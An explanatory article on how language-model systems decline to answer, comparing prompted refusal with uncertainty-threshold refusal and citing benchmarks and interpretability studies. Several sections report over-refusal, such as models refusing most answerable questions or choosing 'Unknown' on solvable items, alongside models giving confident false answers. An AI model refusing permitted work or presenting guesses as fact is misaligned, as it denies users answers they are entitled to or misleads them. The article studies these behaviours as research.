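# Refusing by instruction and refusing by estimated uncertainty in language-model systems

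## What are the two ways for a system to decide not to answer?

A large language model generates text by continuing the text it receives. It usually answers a question whether or not it has what it needs to answer correctly. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or when the material given to the model does not support it. One response is to build models that get more questions right. Another is to have the system decline questions it cannot answer reliably, which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and includes responses ranging from a flat "I don't know" to an answer that expresses doubt.

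"System" here means the model and the ordinary code around it, which assembles the input, passes it to the model and handles the output. A refusal can come from either part.

In **instructed refusal**, the decision not to answer comes from the model. The builder adds an instruction to the prompt (the text the model receives) to decline when it cannot answer, and the decision appears in the generated text. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement to test models that answer from supplied documents. Its prompt required each model either to answer or to output a code giving the reason for refusal, such as missing information or contradictory sources. The surrounding software only has to recognise the refusal, which is easy with a fixed code but harder with free prose, because a model can decline and then offer a guess in the same sentence. Wen and colleagues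 class this as partial abstention.

In **uncertainty-based refusal** the decision sits in a rule outside the generated text. The system computes a score for how uncertain the output is and refuses when the score crosses a threshold. Wen and colleagues write the rule in terms of confidence, which is uncertainty turned upside down. For a question x and a generated answer y, the confidence c(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1, and the system refuses when

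c(x, y) < θ

where θ is a threshold that the builder picks. With θ at 0.7, an answer with confidence 0.8 goes through to the user, and the software replaces an answer with confidence 0.6 by a refusal. The model need not generate a word about its own limits. The score can come from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, or from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely several sampled answers to one question are spread over different meanings. It can also come from a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

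Prompting a model to output its confidence as a number is a borderline case. Wen and colleagues list this among the methods of uncertainty estimation, and it fits the definition above if a rule in the software compares the number with a threshold. If the builder instead prompts the model to answer only when it is at least 70% sure, the method is instructed refusal, because no rule outside the model handles a number.

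Neither term covers the refusal of harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may well have the information, but it declines because the answer could cause harm. Wen and colleagues score agreement with human values separately and give it its own threshold, and Muhamed and colleagues distinguish "compliance refusal" from the refusals they test.

### Answerability and correctness

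A question can be a bad one to answer for two quite different reasons, and a small database shows the difference. Suppose a shop keeps a table of its orders for one year, with three columns, and suppose for simplicity that the table has only four rows:

| Customer | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Adler | 3 March | 120 |
| Brandt | 17 March | 80 |
| Adler | 2 April | 45 |
| Costa | 9 April | 300 |

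An employee types questions in English. A language model turns each one into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database runs the query.

The question "What was the total in March?" can be answered from the table, and the total is 200. The model can still get it wrong by writing a query that runs without an error message. A query that leaves out the date condition returns 545, and one that counts the March orders instead of adding up their amounts returns 2.

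"Which customers are most satisfied?" has no answer in this table because no column records satisfaction. A model can still write a query, for example one that ranks customers by how much they spent. The database will then return Costa, and better SQL would not make that answer right.

"Who are our best customers?" is ambiguous. If "best" means the highest spending, the answer is Costa with 300. If it means the most orders, the answer is Adler with two. Nothing in the table indicates which meaning is intended.

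*Answerability* is whether a question has a determinate answer, given the information available. *Correctness* is whether the answer that the model gives to an answerable question is right. The March question passes on answerability whatever the model does with it, while the other two fail before the model has written anything. *LatentRefusal* (2026), a paper on exactly this kind of database system, keeps the word "unanswerable" for questions like the one about satisfaction, which the available columns cannot ground, and treats ambiguous questions as a separate class. There is a practical reason to keep them apart. The employee can repair the ambiguous question in a few words by saying what "best" means, whereas the question about satisfaction needs data that the shop never collected. (The same paper describes instructed refusal as brittle and uncertainty estimates from repeated sampling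 as costly.)

The distinction matters for the two methods because a confidence score attaches to an answer, and answerability belongs to the question. Wen and colleagues remark that model confidence captures answerability poorly, and their formal rule therefore has a separate term for it. Leaving out the term for human values, the system refuses when

a(x) < θₐ or c(x, y) < θ꜀

Here a(x) rates whether the input can be answered at all and does not depend on y, the model's answer. An ideal system would give the question about satisfaction a low a(x). It would give the March question a high a(x) and the answer 545 a low c(x, y). If a system has only one of the two terms, that term also has to detect the cases meant for the other, and it may miss them.

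### Measuring refusals

Take 100 questions to such a system. If it always answered, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong. The 40 may include unanswerable questions, where any answer is wrong, as well as answerable ones that the model gets wrong. Now the builder adds a way of refusing, of either kind, and the system answers 65 questions and refuses 35:

| | Answer would be right | Answer would be wrong | Total |
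|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| System refuses | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

**Coverage** is the share of questions that the system answers, which is 65 of 100, or 65%. **Selective risk** is the share of those answers that are wrong, which is 13 of 65, or 20%. The builder's change halved the risk from 40% to 20% but reduced coverage from 100% to 65%.

The system refused 27 of the 40 questions that it would have got wrong, a **proper refusal** rate of 67.5%. It also refused 8 of the 60 that it would have got right, a **false refusal** rate of 13.3%. Those same 8 make up 23% of the 35 refusals. An employee who has just been refused will care more about the 23% than the 13.3%, because it is the chance that the system would have answered correctly.

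For comparison, a system that refused 35 questions at random would, on average, refuse 21 that it would have got right and 14 that it would have got wrong. That would leave 39 right answers and 26 wrong ones, for a selective risk of 26 out of 65, or 40%, the same as with no refusals. Refusing lowers the risk only if the system refuses a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right.

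False refusal is also harder to measure than it appears from the table, because an evaluator has to find out what the system would have answered. If a rule scored a finished answer and suppressed it, the evaluator can grade that answer. An instructed refusal often leaves no answer to grade, so the evaluator has to ask the question again without the instruction and assume that the instruction affected only whether the system answered.

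Muhamed and colleagues took 100 questions that all the leading models in their test had answered correctly, then altered the questions or the accompanying passages. Some alterations were mild enough that a competent model should still answer. GPT-4o, a now dated model from 2024, refused over 60% of the answerable questions. It failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for refusal, which would look like an excellent result on its own.

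Taken to its extreme, this caution produces a system that refuses everything. On the 100 questions, it would make no errors and have a proper refusal rate of 100%, but its false refusal rate would also be 100% and its coverage would be zero. Its selective risk would be undefined because it would give no answers. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal scores nothing, always answering scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, the selective system scores 52 − 13 = 39, and refusing everything scores 0.

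The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty is k points, the selective system scores 52 − 13k, which is negative when k is greater than 4. A shop that loses more than four times as much from a wrong figure as it gains from a right one would do better with no system than with this one.

### How often current models answer wrongly when they could decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, applies this kind of scoring to the leading ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark of factual questions that measures both what models recall and whether they recognize gaps in their knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer in free text without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus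 the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing.

The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to confuse with selective risk. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. For the system with 65 answers and 35 refusals, it would be 13 of 48, or 27%, compared with a selective risk of 20%.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of the questions right and a net score of 46. The difference between those two figures means that about 22% of its responses were wrong, which leaves only about 10% as refusals or partial answers. When Claude Fable 5.1 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, although declining would not have lowered its net score. Google's Gemini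 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the same results, at 4%, so the behaviour varies widely among leading models.

However, a low rate is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. On the benchmark's earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual knowledge.

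The same trade-off appears between much stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared that model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also on the earlier questions. (Since Artificial Analysis (2026) removed, added and revised questions in October, these figures should not be mixed with the current ones; Argon's rate on the old set was 15%.) Converted into the measures above, with partial answers left out, the results look like this:

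| Per 100 questions, earlier set | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong answers (approx.) | 7.5 | 19 |
| Coverage (approx.) | 58% | 82% |
| Selective risk (approx.) | 13% | 23% |
| Published net score | 42 | 43 |

The net scores are almost equal because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and between 11 and 12 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does at least a quarter more harm than a right answer does good, Argon would score higher.

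## How does a model follow an instruction to refuse?

Suppose the builder of the shop's system adds a sentence to the prompt: "Say you do not know if the answer is not in the table." An employee then asks which customers are most satisfied. The added sentence is more text in front of the question, and it can only work by changing which words the model is likely to produce next. No part of the software checks whether the table has a satisfaction column.

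### From the instruction to the first words of the reply

A model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses all the text so far (the instruction, the table, the question and whatever it has already written) to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The reply would otherwise most likely open with the start of an SQL query, but the instruction raises the probability of tokens that open a refusal. Once "I do not" is part of the text, "know" is a very likely continuation, so the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

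Some invented numbers show what such a shift does. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the instruction adds 2 to the log-odds of a refusal on every question:

| Question | Chance of refusal without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Total in March (answerable) | 2% | 13% |
| Best customers (ambiguous) | 10% | 45% |
| Most satisfied customers (unanswerable) | 30% | 76% |

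The unanswerable question now usually gets a refusal, as the builder wanted, but the March question also gets one 13% of the time, so false refusals rise too. A better instruction would raise the refusal rate a lot for the unanswerable question and hardly at all for the March question. This is possible only if the model's internal activations differ between the two questions and training has linked that difference to producing the words of a refusal.

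There is some evidence for such a link. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first round the models had to pick one of the four. In the second, the prompt offered a fifth option for declining and told the model to use it if no answer was clearly correct. (Every question did have a correct answer.) GPT-4o, on which most of the analysis rests, declined more often on questions where it had given its first-round answer a low probability. With c for that probability, after a correction that brings it into line with actual accuracy, the fitted curve is roughly

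chance of declining = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 0.77) / 0.20))

GPT-4o declined about 79% of the time at c = 0.5 and still declined about 29% of the time at c = 0.95. It behaved as if it had a threshold near 77%, but its refusal rate fell only gradually as c rose. Its refusals were not much better than random, since accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% while coverage fell from 100% to 43%.

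To test for cause and effect, the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025. They used the model's confidence margin, which is the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. They subtracted the average activations on low-margin questions from the average on high-margin ones, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. This large effect is less surprising than it looks, because the margin includes the model's confidence in declining, so the researchers had partly built the tendency to decline into the adjustment they used to change it. The result still shows that the decision depends on an internal state that differs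 between questions. A model that gives a high probability to a false answer will therefore tend to answer despite the instruction.

### What training contributes

After its first training on large amounts of text, a model only continues text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example replies, train it further on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally reward it for correct results in areas such as mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how each stage affects refusal in Tülu 3, a family of open models with a published version for each stage. The first two stages mostly made the models decline more of the unanswerable questions. However, training on example replies made them decline far fewer of the questions that lacked a needed detail, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions. Rewarding correct results made the models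 decline less often when they should have.

Two reasoning models from early 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did 24% worse on average than the models they were built from. Their intermediate steps often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway. These models are old, but any model rewarded only for correct answers is likely to have the same problem, because declining earns no reward.

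Reinforcement learning can reward a model for declining to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a short answer 1 point if it was right, 0 if it was wrong and 0.1 if the model declined, with a deduction for bad formatting. A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so declining earns more only when p is below 10%. That threshold is low, and a developer more worried about wrong answers would want a higher reward for declining or a penalty for errors. Even so, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, declined 5.5% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before the training and 74% to 78% afterwards, depending on the training variant. The researchers also plotted the progress of one run on another small model. Its false answers to trivia questions fell steeply within the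 first 40 training steps, while right answers became noticeably more common only later, which suggests that declining is easier to learn than facts.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much this training depends on the instruction. Only half of their training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model seems to have learned to decline when told to, rather than when a question has no answer. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put an explicit instruction in the system prompt, the text they place before every conversation.

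A drop to zero is unusual and should not be taken as a general rule. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2026 on 889 unanswerable questions without instructing them to refuse. Each question needed several steps of reasoning, one of which could not be completed. The best model, which had a search tool, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. GPT-5.4 did so on 28.5% without search and 25.2% with it. Current models therefore sometimes refuse without being told to, but on questions like these they do so less than half the time, so an instruction could still help considerably.

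### What instructions achieve

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt that describes the situations in which a model should not answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions that lack context and questions whose answers changed after the model's training. With the prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models declined to answer a larger share of the unanswerable questions. Unnecessary refusals did not increase enough to significantly lower precision, the share of refusals that were called for. Still, Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current models.

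RefusalBench is a harder test of the instruction itself. Its prompt tells the model to either answer or output a refusal code. Language models followed 176 recipes to make the 1,600 altered questions in its single-passage set. One kind of alteration adds a contradiction, such as two different figures for the same revenue. Another removes a fact needed for the answer. In a third, the question asks for a level of detail that the passage does not support, such as a city's average income when the passage gives only two salaries. A refusal counts as accurate only if the code matches the flaw.

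Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did best, with a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. On a second set, which had several documents to read for each question, its refusal accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These figures combine two abilities, noticing that something is wrong and giving the right reason for it. A model can do the first without the second. Although GPT-4o was cautious, it picked the right code only 54.1% of the time. Across all models, a quarter of the outputs on the single-passage set were the code for missing information, which the models used as a catch-all. The wrong code does little harm in a system that only has to withhold bad answers. It would matter in the shop, because an employee who is told that data is missing will give up on a question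 that a few words of clarification could have fixed.

Muhamed and colleagues also found that models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates on the single-passage set. This is the pattern to expect from the invented table above if the instruction mostly raised the chance of refusal for all questions. Training can weaken the trade-off. In the OLMo-2 family of open models, versions trained on pairs of better and worse replies had higher refusal accuracy at every size than versions trained only on example replies, up to 3.4 times as high. They also answered more questions correctly at every size but one.

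### How much the wording matters

In a further round of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues put a number into the instruction. The model was to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, give the answer if the estimate exceeded T%, and otherwise output "5", which stood for a request for help. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. (The comparison with T happens inside the model, so this is still instructed refusal.)

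A prompt that worked for three other models failed on Gemma 3 27B. The model declined fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%, and only 34.4% above it. The threshold in the prompt had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt with the same answer format. Thirteen of them each led Gemma to decline more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

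A threshold of 100% is a good test because no estimate can exceed it, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would decline every question. With seven of the 20 paraphrases, Gemma declined no more than 80% of questions at that threshold. Kumaran and colleagues continued with the paraphrase that reached 100%, which was reasonable because they wanted to know whether the model could follow such a rule at all. A builder, however, could not tell from reading the prompts which would work, because the failed prompt and the successful one differ in ways a human reader would hardly notice (for instance, "First rate on a scale" became "Begin by judging on a 0–100 scale").

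The position of the instruction matters as well. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three small open models 900 questions about images, none of which the image could settle. They compared three instructions, placing each one before or after the question. The first told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The second was a general one: "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why." The third concerned only harmful requests, and since the questions were harmless it should have had no effect. The models refused the following shares of the questions:

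| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 27% | 35% |
| Evidence, before the question | 41% | 65% | 65% |
| Evidence, after the question | 33% | 57% | 80% |
| General, before the question | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| General, after the question | 47% | 45% | 62% |
| Harmful requests, before the question | 27% | 33% | 33% |
| Harmful requests, after the question | 24% | 27% | 32% |

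Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered the two InternVL models' scores by about eight points and raised Qwen's by fifteen, so no single position is best for all models. The smallest model refused more often under the vague instruction than under the precise one. Its refusal rate also rose by 10 to 13 points under the instruction about harmful requests, which was unrelated to the questions. At least some of its refusals were therefore a response to the mention of refusing and had little to do with the image.

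Two prompts with similar overall refusal rates can also lead a model to refuse different questions. When the researchers moved an instruction from before the question to after it, between 14% and 24% of the questions switched from an answer to a refusal or back, even where the overall rate hardly changed. A builder who compares two prompts only by their refusal rates would miss these switches.

### An "Unknown" option on its own

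A prompt can produce refusals without saying when to refuse. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, simply added the word "Unknown" to the list of permitted answers. They used two sets of 500 true/false questions, in which the model reads some premises and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. FLD consists of artificial logic puzzles, and FOLIO of premises that people wrote in ordinary language. Every question had a definite answer, half of them "true" and half "false". The three main models were small, cheap members of current families:

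| Model and question set | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | "Unknown" chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

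On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. Synonyms such as "Indeterminate" had the same effect, and so did unrelated words. When the third option was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it at a rate within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option within the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

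The researchers then took the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models answered about 66% correctly. When asked why they had abstained, they chose "the question cannot be answered" over "I am not able to answer it" in at least 94.6% of cases. In the terms of the shop example, they treated a problem of correctness as one of answerability.

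Ling and colleagues conclude that the option to abstain makes models deny an ability they have. This is partly right, but guessing alone gives 50% on true/false questions, so 66% is weaker evidence of ability than it sounds. A model that knew the answers to 32% of these questions and guessed the rest would also score 66%. On that reading, most of the abstentions were on questions the model could only guess at.

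Offering the "Unknown" option lowered average accuracy, but it also reduced errors. Without the option, about 21% of the answers were wrong. With it, the models answered 65.5% of the questions and got about 6% of the full set wrong, for a selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) of about 9%. This rate is lower than 21%, so the models did not abstain at random. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on a separate set of questions for which it was the correct answer. If a right answer earns one point, offering the option raises the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.35 points.

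Adding an "Unknown" option barely affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On four sets of 500 questions, covering science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning, the models chose "Unknown" for between 0.2% and 7.4% of the questions, and accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points. The format does not explain the difference from the true/false questions, because those produced nearly as many abstentions when the researchers relabelled the options A, B and C. Difficulty does not explain it either, because GPT-5.4-nano got only half of the multiple-choice logic questions right and still chose "Unknown" for just 5.6% of them. One possible explanation is that a third option, whatever its name, leads the models to treat FLD and FOLIO as three-way tasks. Both datasets originally include "Unknown" as a correct label for conclusions that the premises do not settle.

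Ling and colleagues attribute the effect to fine-tuning on example replies. Some of those examples are refusals because the question has no answer, others because it is too hard, and the training treats both alike. In the Gemma 4 family, the smaller fine-tuned models chose "Unknown" much more often than their counterparts without fine-tuning, but this difference was mostly gone in the two largest models. This suggests that the effect may be weak in the strongest current models, which the study did not test.

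They also argue that the models reach the right answer internally and override it at the last moment. As evidence, they used a small classifier to identify the conclusion of each model's written reasoning, and in 40.6% of the abstentions that conclusion was the correct label. The classifier is imprecise, though. Even without the "Unknown" option, it failed to recover the correct label for 34.4% of the questions, while the models themselves were wrong on only about 21%.

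### Recognising the refusal

After the model replies, the software has to determine whether the reply is a refusal. Unless the prompt specifies a fixed code for refusals, a search for common refusal phrases can miss a refusal that uses none of them, such as "The table does not record satisfaction". It can also mistake an answer such as "I don't know of any customer who spent more than Costa" for a refusal, because it contains "I don't know".

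Researchers therefore use a second language model as a judge. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to decide whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Xie and colleagues needed finer labels to separate refusals for the right reason from those for a wrong or vague reason, and their judge agreed with people on 75 of 86 replies (87.2%). Such error rates are tolerable in a benchmark with thousands of questions, but in a working system each error affects a user, because the software either treats a refusal as an answer or discards a good answer.

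Some replies cannot be sorted because they both refuse and answer. Suresh and colleagues counted these separately and found that, with their three models as released, 0.8% to 9.1% of replies combined refusal language with a real attempt at an answer, depending on the model and the instruction. After the researchers trained the models on 10,000 examples to make them refuse more, the share rose to as much as 33.2%, in InternVL3-2B. The same training run raised that model's refusal rate to 83.9% without an instruction and 99.1% with one, so the training would have looked successful from the refusal rate alone.

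In such a reply, the model in the shop's system might first say that the table has no data on satisfaction and then give a query that ranks customers by spending. If the software looks for a query, it will run this one and show the employee Costa's name. Checking for a refusal first would prevent this, but it would also discard correct queries that the model prefaced with a needless warning. The obvious remedy would be a fixed output format with one field for the decision and another for the query, where the software ignores the query whenever the decision field contains a refusal. Suresh and colleagues did not test such a format.

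## Why can the instruction fail when the model hallucinates?

Arguably, an instruction to refuse will fail mostly on questions for which the model can produce a convincing false answer, rather than on those where no particular answer stands out. The same model computes both the answer and the decision to withhold it, so a computation that yields a plausible answer also makes the question look answerable. If so, the model will refuse least often where a user is most likely to believe the false answer.

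Suppose the builder of the shop's system collects 40 questions that the model should refuse. In 25 of them, such as a question about Adler's shoe size, no answer stands out. In the other 15, such as the one about the most satisfied customers, a plausible false answer does. With the instruction in place, the (invented) results are:

| | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer stands out | 24 | 1 | 96% |
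| A plausible falsehood stands out | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| All 40 questions | 27 | 13 | 67.5% |

The instruction fails on only one of the 25 easy questions but on 12 of the 15 hard ones, a difference hidden by the overall failure rate of about a third. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions. The same model would refuse 86.5% of a set with 35 easy questions and five hard ones, but only 39% of a set with ten easy and 30 hard. A builder who writes test questions by thinking of data that is obviously missing will get mostly easy ones, and so will overestimate how often the instruction works.

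### Familiar names and the default refusal

The argument assumes that answering and refusing depend on the same computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two are connected in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The researchers built a stand-in for the model from "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features made a given output word more or less likely. They then checked these findings by increasing or decreasing the activity of some features in the original model.

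When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and declined to answer, although the prompt did not tell it to. It had no information about that name. Features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them and made an apology more likely. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, because features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant switch them on.

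When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features that respond to familiar people and to questions with known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strengthened these "known" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they weakened them on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

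A model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer the question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline here too.

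These cases support the argument only if it is corrected in two ways. Different features promote answering and refusing, but both depend on whether the model recognises the name. The false answer also need not form before the refusal weakens. In the Batkin question, the sport features were already promoting an answer, but the model still refused. In the Karpathy question, the familiar name seems to have weakened the refusal, and the model then gave an answer that fitted what it had learned about him. On this account, familiarity with the subject, rather than the plausible falsehood, makes the question look answerable, and it also supplies the material for the falsehood.

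*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, had already reported similar evidence. They found directions in a model's internal activations that indicate whether it recognises a named entity, such as a person or film. Adjusting the activations along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They had found the directions in the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training gave an existing signal a new use. The directions also disrupted how the model normally moves facts about a name to the position where it forms the answer. The same signal therefore affects both recall and refusal, which largely fits the argument.

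However, this evidence covers only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. They had to force features well beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and raising the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. They also studied facts that a model recalls about named people, so we can only guess that a similar signal determines whether the model detects that the shop's table has no satisfaction column. The prompts in these cases also contained no instruction to refuse, and an explicit one might sometimes overcome the effect of a familiar name.

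### Training a model to refuse convincing falsehoods

If a model represents a plausible falsehood and a correct answer in much the same way, even training should struggle to teach it to refuse one and give the other. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. They had it complete 12,293 factual statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". It got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

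They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the statement. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name, so that later steps of the computation could not read it directly, and compared the probabilities of possible next words before and after. A large change means that the answer depended heavily on the name. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

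The paper's example of an associated hallucination is giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. The city is closely linked to him, but he was born in Honolulu. If the model has learned almost nothing about a person, it may just name some city, which would be an unassociated hallucination. Llama produced 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They trained another copy the same way, using 1,000 associated hallucinations instead. They then tested each copy on 200 examples of each kind.

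The copy trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new ones, but only 28% of the associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. On these figures, the training had not taught it to distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

Training a copy of the model directly on associated hallucinations helped little. The copy refused 33% of new associated hallucinations and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's final internal state. It ranked an associated hallucination as more suspect than a correct answer 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For unassociated hallucinations, the figure was 93%. The signal for associated hallucinations was evidently too weak for the model to learn to refuse reliably from 1,000 examples.

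Applying the first copy's refusal rates to all 12,293 statements gives a rough idea of what this means for users:

| | Original model | After training on unassociated hallucinations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,470 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 1,330 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,010 |
| Associated share of all hallucinations | 16% | 43% |

The training would remove almost three quarters of the false answers, but also about 30% of the correct ones. Many of the remaining false answers would have a real link to the subject, which makes a user less likely to question them.

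The size of the problem also depends on how popular the subject of a question is. Cheang and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. For the least popular subjects, 1% of the model's answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. For the most popular, the shares were 14% and 34%. The model was right much more often about popular subjects, but its errors about them were much more likely to be associated hallucinations, the kind that training failed to remove.

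Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because the researchers counted a wrong answer as associated only if it depended on the subject's name more than correct answers did on average. The difference in refusal rates after training does not follow from this definition, but a larger model or more training examples might narrow it. Training, unlike an instruction, changes the model itself, so one might expect it to be more powerful, but the experiment did not compare the two.

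### Is the claim circular?

One objection to the whole argument is that the claim "the instruction fails when the model hallucinates" may be true merely by definition. If the model answers an unanswerable question instead of refusing, that answer already counts as a hallucination.

The objection would be right if the builder had sorted the 40 questions after seeing the replies. Anyone who infers from an answer that the model had a plausible falsehood available will always find a low refusal rate among the questions sorted that way.

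To avoid this, the builder can first ask every question without the instruction and record which answers the model fabricates. The builder can then ask the same questions with the instruction and count how many of the fabrications become refusals. This test could show that the claim is false, because the instruction might stop all of them.

Suresh and colleagues' 900 image questions allow a rough calculation of this sort, because none could be answered from the image. InternVL3-8B refused 27% of them without an instruction and 65% with the evidence instruction placed before the question. Even if the model still refused every question in the original 27%, the other 38 percentage points must have come from the 73% it had not refused. The instruction therefore led it to refuse at least 52% of the questions it had previously failed to refuse. The same calculation gives at least 31% for InternVL3-2B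 and 46% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The defensible claim is that an instruction to refuse fails more often on some fabrications than on others, since it cannot fail every time the model would otherwise hallucinate. A test of this claim has to compare fabrications with each other. Comparing questions that the model answered without the instruction with questions that it declined would not be enough. A model that already tends to decline a question will probably still decline it when told to, so the two groups would differ even if the plausibility of the fabrication had no effect.

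A better test would keep only the questions on which the model fabricates an answer every time without the instruction. Before adding the instruction, the builder would sort these questions by how strongly the model favours its false answer, or by how much that answer depends on the subject. A falsehood that the model repeats across samples can also mislead an uncertainty estimate. The test should use several versions of the instruction, because refusal rates change with the wording. It should also include answerable questions about the same subjects to catch false refusals.

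Such a test can be small. If the 40 questions had gone through this procedure and the instruction worked equally well on both groups, a split at least as uneven as 24 of 25 against 3 of 15 would occur by chance about once in a million times.

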